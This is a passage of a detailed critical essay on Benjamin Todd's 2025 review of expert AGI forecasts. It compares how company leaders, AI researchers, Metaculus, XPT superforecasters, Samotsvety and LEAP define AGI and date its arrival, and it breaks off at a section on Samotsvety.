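# Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts of AGI

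## What does the review say, and how does it reach its conclusion?

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd published a short review of when five groups expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. The review is now online as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. There is no agreed method for predicting when AGI will arrive, and the groups included people who build AI systems, academics who study them, and people who know little about AI but have a good record of forecasting elections and wars. Todd found that every group had shortened its estimates, that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts was especially reliable.

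Todd is president and cofounder of 80,000 Hours, according to its *Author archive*. The nonprofit researches how people can do the most good with their careers and gives its advice free. It gets most of its money from the philanthropic foundation Coefficient Giving. Todd wrote the review for the kind of reader 80,000 Hours mainly aims to help, people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who have some choice about what work they do. He opens from the position of a non-expert who wants an authority to consult but cannot find one.

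The review was also part of a larger project. Todd was writing a careers guide about AGI, and in his summary of it, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, he calls the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 "high enough to act on". The day before the review appeared, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into AGI because it thought AGI by 2030 "plausible". Todd's employer had therefore just committed to a strategy that would have looked odd if the experts had firmly ruled out AGI this decade. That is a good reason to check his figures but not much of a reason to discount them, and he is blunt about the motives of the people with the shortest forecasts.

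### Versions, terms and dates

Todd published the first version of the review, "When do experts expect AGI to arrive?", on the 80,000 Hours website on 21 March 2025. On 9 April he put it on his Substack newsletter as "Shortening AGI timelines: a review of expert forecasts". He also posted it under that title on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for feedback. The title of the website version later changed to "Shrinking AGI timelines".

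Todd has also updated the text's figures from Metaculus, a public website that combines many people's probability forecasts into one. An earlier copy of 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* uses figures from December 2024, which are a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. The current copy uses figures from February 2026, which are 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Todd did not update the summary table, where the Metaculus entry is still 2027, from January 2025. That is two years earlier than the 2029 date in the text above it.

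Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2045. Her 25% date is 2032 and her median date is 2045, and she puts the other half of her probability on later years or on AGI never arriving. A colleague with the same median date might have a 25% date of 2042, which would give him much less reason to hurry. A group's forecasts are usually summarized by the middle answer, which barely changes if a few members say "next year" or "in three centuries".

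Todd's table compares 25% dates:

| Group | When it made the forecast | 25% date |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 |

The company leaders are the heads of the firms building the most advanced AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The researchers have recently published work on AI, and thousands of them answered a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues. The Metaculus forecasters are people who chose to answer the site's question about AGI, which had nearly 2,000 responses at the latest count. The XPT, or Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, included 33 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of near-term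 political and economic events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that they stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Samotsvety is a team of highly ranked forecasters who have studied AI more closely than most superforecasters.

Two of the five entries are partly Todd's own inference. Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, and Todd works back from this to 25% by 2029, which is a small and reasonable step. The entry for company leaders is less well supported. Todd writes that they expect AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030, but he does not explain how he gets from that to a 25% chance by 2026. He also gives the XPT year as 2048 in the text and 2047 in the table, a harmless slip. The five groups are not forecasting the same event, since they define AGI differently and the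 company leaders hardly define it.

Todd's choice to tabulate 25% dates instead of medians matters more than any of this. He gives a median for only two of the groups, and both fall after 2030: 2047 for the researchers, and 2031 for Metaculus even on the older figures. A table of medians would have given readers the impression that AGI will probably come after 2030, while the 25% dates give the impression that it might well come sooner, and both are correct. The 25% date is arguably more useful for someone deciding whether to prepare, because people prepare for many things that have a one-in-four chance of happening. But it is easy to misread as the year in which a group expects AGI.

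### From five forecasts to one conclusion

Todd starts from the premise that knowing how AI works and forecasting are different skills. A specialist in one type of algorithm may be unable to judge trends across the whole field, and someone who is good at predicting elections may be unable to judge how a new technology will develop over decades. Todd then finds a different fault in each group. The company leaders see the next systems first but stand to gain financially from optimism, the researchers have no training in forecasting, the XPT superforecasters knew little about AI, and the people on Metaculus and in Samotsvety seem to have come to the subject because AI already interested them.

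Todd thinks no group of experts is reliable enough to defer to, so he puts "some weight on all the groups". He writes that this "averages me out" at the qualitative view that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many think it will take much longer. He concludes that expert opinion can neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon, so dismissing it as science fiction is unjustified.

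Todd states no weights, though, and computes no average. "Averages" refers to a judgement he made in his head, so readers cannot check it or rerun it with different weights.

A reader can do a rough version for him. The plain average of the five dates in the table is 2032. Without the XPT superforecasters, it drops to the middle of 2028, so whether the average falls before or after 2030 depends on one group. Averaging dates is crude, and it is better to average the probabilities the groups give for AGI by a given year. The table implies that the company leaders and Metaculus each give at least a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, and Samotsvety gives 28%. Even on the unfair assumption that the other two groups gave it no chance, an equally weighted average would be about 16%. If the three more bullish groups got only 40% of the total weight, the average would still be at least 10%.

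So Todd's conclusion holds under most assumptions about the missing numbers. A reader would get a negligible probability for 2030 only by giving nearly all the weight to the XPT superforecasters, because the researchers gave a 25% chance by about 2032, and their probability for 2030 cannot have been far below 25%.

Averaging flawed forecasts works well when their errors partly cancel, but three of these five groups may share a bias that no choice of weights will fix. By Todd's own account, the company leaders, the Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety all consist of people who were drawn to AI in the first place, which may have made all three groups too bullish. On the other hand, people who follow a technology closely may also know more about it, in which case their agreement is informative. The review doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the reliability of the 16% above depends on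 it.

The conclusion also claims little. "Neither rule in nor rule out" is consistent with a probability of 10% or 80%, and people holding those two views would plan quite different lives. It is enough to answer someone who says that no serious person expects AGI soon, which seems to be what Todd mainly wanted it to do.

### The aeroplane analogy

The best-known passage in the review comes at the end of its discussion of AI researchers. In the 80,000 Hours text, Todd argues that if 30% of experts say your aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, you should act as if there is a significant risk of an explosion, rather than do nothing because there is no consensus.

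The plane analogy works as a reply to people who treat disagreement among experts as permission to carry on as before, since carrying on is itself a bet that the reassuring experts are right. But the analogy is persuasive more because of the stakes than because of the 30%. An explosion would kill the passengers, while missing the flight would only waste an afternoon, so most would get off even if 3% of the engineers were worried.

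Todd's analogy between AI researchers and aircraft engineers assumes that the worried 30% have good grounds. Engineers have inspected thousands of planes and know how they fail, so when a third of them are alarmed, that is evidence about the plane. The researchers have no comparable experience, because nobody has seen AGI arrive. Todd has also just explained at length why he is sceptical of their specific numbers, which makes it strange to treat them as having the engineers' authority. He could argue more simply that if the experts are unreliable, we are ignorant, and ignorance does not rule out AGI soon either. That seems right to me, but it requires no expertise and does not depend on the 30% being worried.

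 In plainer terms, the case would then rest on ignorance and high stakes, and a count of experts would add nothing to it.

The analogy also misdescribes the survey and understates its result. Todd's imaginary experts split into two camps, each sure of its answer, whereas the real researchers gave probabilities, and the median answer was a 25% chance by the early 2030s. A closer analogy would be a room of engineers in which half put the chance of an explosion at 25% or higher, which most passengers would find at least as alarming.

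A passenger who fears a plane crash can choose not to board, but no response to AGI is as easy or as certain to work. Todd thinks AGI could speed up cancer research as well as put new weapons within reach, so it takes a separate argument to show that its arrival would be dangerous. People who accept that argument still disagree about whether to slow development, regulate it, or join the companies and try to steer them. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the careers guide, Todd says it is extremely hard to know whether one's efforts make things better or worse. His advice there is correspondingly mild for most people. He suggests spending 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then applying for jobs, while keeping a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer. A modest probability can justify that much, but anything drastic would need more support than the aeroplane comparison provides.

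### Reasoning from the causes of progress

Todd ends the review by saying he mostly prefers to think about the question "bottom up", starting from what makes AI improve. This preference follows from his verdict on the forecasters. If none of them has a record on this kind of question, weighing their forecasts more carefully will not help much, whereas anyone can measure past trends in computing power, spending and test results and extrapolate them.

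Todd does this in a companion article, "The case for AGI by 2030", which he published on Substack on 6 April 2025. He argues that AI has improved because each year developers use about four times more computing power for training and get about three times more out of it through better algorithms, and because they have learned to make models reason, think for longer and carry out tasks on their own. He thinks these trends can continue until about 2028, but that money, electricity, chips and researchers will start to run short between then and 2032. Either AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to keep its own progress going, or progress slows markedly.

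The 80,000 Hours article is now titled *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. In an October 2026 update, Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though he still thinks the company leaders are too optimistic. This position is firmer than any in the review, and he bases it mainly on the trends, with the survey of experts as supporting evidence.

Reasoning from trends still requires judgement about which trends matter and how far along them AGI lies. It is probably not independent of the expert forecasts either, since the people on Metaculus and in Samotsvety can look at the same graphs. Trends can also mislead a careful reader. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and 97% in 2030. 80,000 Hours reports that AI had already saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

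## What exactly was each group asked, and what did it answer?

Todd notes what each group meant by AGI beside its date in his table. On the 80,000 Hours page, the note for both the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety is "Same definition as above", meaning the Metaculus question, but neither group answered that question. The original surveys and posts show that the groups forecast different events, some much harder to bring about than others. The company leaders were not answering a survey.

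### Company leaders

Todd's "2–5 years" summarizes what the leaders said in essays and interviews, and is probably based on three sets of remarks from January 2025. Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no year there, but told Bloomberg that month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay on export controls that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis said in a podcast interview that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means between 2028 and 2030.

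The AI company leaders did not mean the same thing by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in an October 2024 essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific invention. An AI that did most office work competently but never had an original idea might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail the other two. The forecasting company FutureSearch compiled a tracker of individuals' AGI dates, including Amodei's, and its author concedes that a shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people listed.

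Todd doesn't explain how he got from "2–5 years" to a 25% chance by 2026. He may have treated the range as the middle 50% of the leaders' probability, which would put 25% before the two-year mark, and two years from January 2025 is the end of 2026. This is a guess about his method, and none of the three remarks contains a percentage. The 25% figure is consistent with Amodei's best guess of 2026 or 2027, but hard to reconcile with Hassabis's range, which began in 2028.

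It is also hard to hold anyone to remarks like these. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Elon Musk had said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was a year away, and suspected that technology executives keep predicting the breakthrough the same number of years ahead. Todd's figure of "25% by the end of 2026" is more testable than anything the leaders actually said, because it has a fixed date, whereas "three to five years" can be repeated every year.

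### AI researchers

The researchers' row comes from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for a reply. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, 15% of the people they reached. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. This eases the worry that the survey mainly attracted AGI enthusiasts, but it also means that most respondents were giving an opinion on something they had not studied closely.

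The date in Todd's table comes from the 1,714 people who answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence". The survey defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. They were also to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out the chance of delay from a war or a disaster. Todd paraphrases the definition as "better or more cheaply", which makes it much easier to meet, because a machine that did every task more cheaply than humans but worse would count.

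Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. These figures come from averaging everyone's probabilities, though Todd calls them "the median estimate". A minority with very early forecasts can pull an average up, so half the researchers did not necessarily give at least a 25% chance by the early 2030s.

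The paper's text contains no 25% date either, but one of its charts marks the span from 25% to 75% for each milestone, and Todd may have read his "about 2032" from that. The figure is sound enough, since a single gamma curve through the two published points crosses 25% in about 2033.

The wording of the question changed the answer by about 17 years. A random half of the respondents named the years by which they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or roughly 2040, and the second after 34 years, or roughly 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Todd doesn't mention that the often-quoted 2047 combines two quite different answers.

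#### Tasks and occupations

A separate group of 774 respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged curve reaches a 10% probability in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The 50% date is 69 years later than the one for "every task", although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks.

Todd suggests that respondents may have imagined people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines were better at everything, or that they may not have been thinking carefully. The first explanation doesn't fit the survey very well. The instructions told respondents to set aside jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, and before giving a date they had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers was in computing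 and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), so the AI researchers seem to have been thinking more of work like their own than of the priesthood.

Todd's table lists "inconsistent" answers among the researchers' weaknesses. Carelessness may be part of the reason, but this inconsistency is between two groups who were asked different questions, so no individual need have contradicted himself. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, explains on its page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations.

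Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Those asked about occupations first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The effect of thinking about particular jobs seems the most plausible cause, because it is easier to agree that machines will do "every task" in the abstract than when imagining a surgeon's work. If so, the 2047 date may be partly a result of people not picturing particular jobs. A reader who prefers the occupations version would have to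 move the researchers' 25% date from the early 2030s to the 2060s.

#### Two figures that do not check out

Todd writes that the researchers gave a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079. That figure is not in the paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures of 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. A straight line between those two points reaches 20% in about 2057 and 31% by 2079. The researchers expected occupations to be automated later than tasks, but probably not as late as Todd's figure implies.

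He also gives a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033, with 10% by 2043 in a footnote. These numbers are not in the paper's text or tables. Todd seems to be quoting the middle answer from only the half of the sample who answered with probabilities, since 2033 and 2043 are 10 and 20 years after the survey, two of the intervals that half was asked about. That half consistently gave later dates, which would explain why the 5% figure conflicts with the 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s. Doing every task includes doing AI research, so one person could not coherently give both answers. The two figures most likely come from different people and different ways of combining answers, and they should not be presented together as one group's opinion.

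### Metaculus

The Metaculus forecast comes from question 5121 on the site, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Anyone with an account can enter a forecast and revise it later. The betting site Manifold runs a copy under the same title that sets out the four conditions a single AI system must meet:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and do their best to unmask it as a machine.
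- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions assembled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first attempt at each.

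The system must also be "unified", meaning, for example, that it can explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the model car. Four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

Todd objects that the four conditions are both too strict and too lax. They are too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most remote jobs years before any machine could build the model Ferrari. They are too lax because none of them requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might meet all four and still be unable to hold down a job. Both objections are right, and they don't cancel out. A system has to meet every condition, so the forecast date is in effect the date of the slowest one. If the slowest is building the Ferrari, the date is probably too late as a forecast of AI doing office work. If robotics advances quickly, the date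 could be too early as a forecast of AI doing research. Readers can't tell which correction to make without a separate forecast for robotics.

The question is also loose in a way Todd doesn't mention. It can resolve on a demonstration, the vote of a three-person committee, or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. The third option gives some influence over the outcome to company leaders, whom Todd discounts because they have an interest in hype. The word "credible" limits that influence, but forecasters still have to allow for the chance that an announcement resolves the question before any robot has built a car.

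### XPT superforecasters

In the tournament, between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave a date for "advanced AI". *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reproduces the question, which has four conditions. Three resemble the Metaculus ones: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, wide-ranging exam questions, and the APPS programming problems. The fourth is learning to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play. Unlike the Metaculus question, it does not require a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes its conditions as weaker than those of the harder of two AGI questions on Metaculus, which is the one in Todd's table.

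The label "same definition" is wrong, and it makes the two groups' forecasts look closer than they were, because the superforecasters gave a far later date than Metaculus for an easier test. Their median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, so the typical superforecaster thought even this easier milestone had only a 5% chance of being reached by 2035.

The forecasters never gave a 25% date. The tournament asked for the years at which they put the chance at 5%, 50% and 95%, so Todd, or someone he relied on, must have estimated it. The midpoint between the 5% date, 2035, and the 50% date, 2060, is 2047.5, which would give the 2047 in his table if rounded down and the 2048 in his text if rounded up. The midpoint corresponds to a 27.5% chance, so it is slightly late for a 25% date, but a straight line gives 2046 and the difference is trivial.

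The choice of question matters much more. Another question in the same tournament asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which puts the 25% date at around 2054. A follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, used a more demanding definition: cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an economic transformation just as profound. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave this a 13% chance by 2070, so any 25% date would be after 2070.

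These answers can be consistent, since someone could expect a machine to pass exams and fool judges in 2060 and still doubt that it would replace workers by 2070. Two answers within the follow-up are harder to reconcile. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which is nearly the same claim. They had no financial incentive in the follow-up and didn't discuss their answers with each other, whereas in the tournament they worked in teams for prizes, which is some reason to trust the tournament answers more. But Todd's readers want to know about AI that matches people across most mental work, and the 2047 date is for the easiest of the three milestones.

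The table also leaves out the tournament's experts. The 23 or 24 who answered the "advanced AI" question gave a median date of 2046, fourteen years earlier than the superforecasters, and the nine who specialised in AI gave the same year. Five of those nine also answered the question about Bostrom's affirmation, and gave it a 9% chance by 2030. Nine people are too few to be strong evidence, but they answered the same question as the superforecasters under the same rules, so differing definitions can't explain the gap between the two groups.

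### Samotsvety

Samotsvety made its forecast at a meeting on 21 January 2023, at the request of Epoch AI, which was preparing a review of AI forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question but reduced it to a single test, which does not involve robotics. Under this definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the real people taking part.

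The forecasters knew that the definition was imperfect and agreed to interpret it "in spirit". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, argued that the test's judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that fooled them might be too expensive or too heavily regulated to change much. Interpreting the test in spirit addresses some of this, but each forecaster has to decide what the spirit is.

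Eight people submitted numbers. Their probabilities for AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, with a mean of 31%. Their median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. The mean of those dates was 2041, but two late ones raised it, and the middle of the eight was 2038. Samotsvety noted that the 2030 figure depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, and guessed that the probability would be roughly 20% higher if China did neither. The AI researchers were told to assume no such disruption, so the gap between the two groups would be wider if Samotsvety had assumed the same.

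Todd's figure for 2030 is 28%, while the Forecasting Research Institute quotes 31%. Both come from the same eight Samotsvety forecasters. Epoch AI's review of forecasts lists 28%, which it got by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. David Atkinson, who did the fitting, said in a comment on the Forum post that he used gamma curves, as the researchers' survey did, and combined them with the geometric mean of the odds. The curve fitting seems to account for most of the difference, because Samotsvety got 30% by applying the same kind of averaging to its raw answers.

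The original 31% is the better number to quote. Epoch AI's version reaches a 10% chance in 2024, but none of the eight forecasters gave a 10% date earlier than 2025, so the fitted curves distort the early years of the forecast, the part the review relies on. The table is unaffected because both versions put the 25% date at about 2029.

### The table, corrected

The corrected dates still refer to different events. The researchers were given the most demanding definition, which covered every task, including physical ones, so some of the gap between them and Metaculus may come from the definition rather than greater caution. The XPT superforecasters gave late dates for a fairly easy test, so their gap with the other forecasters is the hardest in the review's table to explain by definitions, though they answered before ChatGPT appeared.

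In the table below, "interpolated" marks dates estimated from the probabilities each group gave for other years.

| Group | Forecast made | Event | 25% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | January 2025 | No shared definition | None stated; Todd gives 2026 | None stated; remarks range from 2026 to 2030 |
| AI researchers, "every task" | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2032 | 2047 |
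| AI researchers, "all occupations" | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2060s (interpolated) | 2116 |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | Turing test, exams, programming and robotic assembly in one system | 2027 | 2031 |
| XPT superforecasters, "advanced AI" | October 2022 | Turing test, exams, programming and an Atari game; no robotics | About 2047 (interpolated) | 2060 |
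| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom question | October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 2054 (interpolated) | 2070s (interpolated) |
| XPT superforecasters, follow-up | November 2022 to February 2023 | Cheap AI fully substitutes for human labour, or an equal transformation | After 2070 | After 2070 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with expert help | About 2029 (interpolated) | 2041 |

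## Did every group's forecast really shorten?

Todd's first finding is that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. Metaculus and Samotsvety did, and so did AI researchers between 2022 and 2023. The XPT superforecasters forecast only once, so the tournament can't show whether their estimates shortened. Todd writes on the 80,000 Hours page only that the company leaders "appear to have recently shortened their estimates".

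A forecast of the years remaining until AGI can shorten because time has passed or because the forecaster now expects AGI sooner than before. Suppose two forecasters said in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2050. If one still says 2050 in 2026, her wait has fallen from 30 years to 24 only because six years have passed. If the other now says 2040, his wait has fallen by 16 years, from 30 to 14. Six of those years come from the passage of time and ten from his change of mind. Todd's graph of Metaculus forecasts plots years remaining, so it combines both effects.

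A predicted date can get later even as the wait until that date gets shorter. And if technology executives always place the breakthrough the same number of years ahead, as the commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected, their dates get later every year while the wait stays the same.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts asked the same question about high-level machine intelligence in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues report median dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047, respectively. Between the first two surveys, the median forecast fell from 45 years away to 38, almost entirely because six years had passed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period.

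The sample also changed that year. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022, then added four more venues in 2023 and got about four times as many participants. Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion from this change, and another of their results supports them. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so even if their share of the sample had risen from zero to 100%, that would explain only about 11 of the 13 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. A constant bias would make every date too early, but it would not produce a fall.

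The statistical method can't easily explain the fall either, because Grace and colleagues processed each round in much the same way. The method does affect how reliable the dates are. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted have only two adjustable parameters, so they usually miss at least one of a respondent's three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) refitted the 2023 answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

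The method of combining individual forecasts matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If three researchers give 2%, 5% and 60% for 2035, the mean is about 22% but the median is 5%. The actual answers for the early years are skewed in the same way. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the mean chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years was 18%, and the median was 10%. Todd's 25% date falls in these early years, so the choice of average affects it more than the 2047 date.

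Adamczewski prefers to take medians and to merge the "every task" and "all occupations" questions, which he regards as two wordings of one question. This gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 50% by 2073, whereas the original method gives 2031 and 2047 for tasks alone. He has "very low" confidence that the median is the better way to combine people's forecasts, and most of the shift in the 50% date comes from including occupations. Still, for a reader who accepts the merger, the researchers' 50% date is somewhere in the 2070s, even though it fell sharply in 2023.

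#### The same people, asked twice

Each AI Impacts survey drew a new sample. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a more informative survey by recontacting the 352 people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, and that group's median date had moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the wait from 46 years to 57. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers were becoming more cautious and no evidence that their forecasts were shortening.

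Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of 2018 conference authors, whose median date was 2060. Reanalysing the 2016 survey by the same method gave 2058. The new respondents were asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That milestone is easier than the 2016 one and should have produced an earlier date, though AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the rewording limits comparisons.

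Yet researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved earlier over the same period. In 2016 they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 by 2034. The pattern reversed between 2022 and 2023, when the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier but the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier. Still, researchers do not seem to derive their date for high-level machine intelligence from their dates for individual tasks, and the 13-year shift may reflect a general change of mood as much as a revised view of what machines still have to learn.

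An older poll makes the fall look less striking. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050. They had published a short version of the results in 2014. Zhang and colleagues observe that the dates in such surveys moved later after 2016. The 2047 date therefore brought forecasts back to roughly where they had been about a decade earlier, although the earlier poll used a different set of experts and a different definition.

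AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts shortened further. But the announcement gives no median date, so it doesn't show by how much.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has the most useful record because its forecasters can revise their answers to the same question at any time. The 2020 figures below come from Todd's text, and the later ones from saved copies of the question page.

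| Date of forecast | Median date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | about 50 |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4⅓ |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | 3⅓ |

From 2020 to February 2025 the Metaculus median date moved about 40 years earlier, and the wait shrank by a further five years or so because time had passed. No other group's forecast in the review shortened as much. The caption to Todd's graph says the "mean" estimate fell, but his text says "median", and the saved pages show medians. The difference matters for a forecast with a long tail. In December 2024 Metaculus forecasters put 2.7% of their probability after 2199, which would add more than four years to a mean but hardly affect a median. The caption's "five years" matches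 the Metaculus median from February 2025, so "mean" is probably a slip.

Todd published the review when the Metaculus forecast was near a low point. Over the following year, the forecasters moved their date three years later, to April 2033 on the copy that the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. The wait grew from five years to seven, so the forecast did lengthen. The date then moved earlier again, to September 2032 in the Longterm Wiki's March copy, November 2030 on Metaculus by July, and 15 April 2030 on the latest Metaculus page. That page lists a post from 10 November 2026 among the question's key factors, so the estimate is more recent than that post.

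The latest median is within two weeks of the one from February 2025, but forecasters changed their minds twice in the 22 months between them. Some of the movement may also come from newcomers, since the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 in December 2024 to about 1,900.

### Superforecasters

The closest thing to a second round for the superforecasters is LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started it in 2025 to repeatedly survey experts, superforecasters and the public. The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

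Superforecasters had given a median date of 2060 in the XPT, so their forecast seems to have shortened by 13 years. But the two surveys asked different questions, and some of the differences would make the date later while others would make it earlier. LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical occupations. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, adds that it must cost no more than five times as much as the human. This is much harder than the XPT's milestone, which required passing exams and a Turing test and playing an Atari game, and a harder milestone should have a later date.

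Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the median date earlier, because it excludes the probability each person puts on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. Drawing straight lines between the XPT superforecasters' 5%, 50% and 95% dates gives a rough estimate of an 80% chance of advanced AI by 2100. Under the same assumption, their median would be the date by which they gave advanced AI a 40% chance, which is about 2054. The assumption therefore accounts for about six of the 13 years, and the other seven remain despite the harder definition. Superforecasters' timelines probably did shorten, though the two forecasts came from different people answering different questions.

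It is less clear that experts' forecasts shortened. The XPT's experts gave a median date of 2046 for the easier milestone, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 for the harder one.

LEAP also uses its own panel to settle questions that can't be settled by measurement, so forecasters have to predict how the panelists will vote. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explains, the experts had instead predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match. Someone certain of that result would answer 23% while seeing no chance that most panelists would choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after criticism from a blogger called titotal. The AGI question avoids that error because it asks for a date instead of a share of votes, but a panel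 can still be slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

### Samotsvety and Eli Lifland

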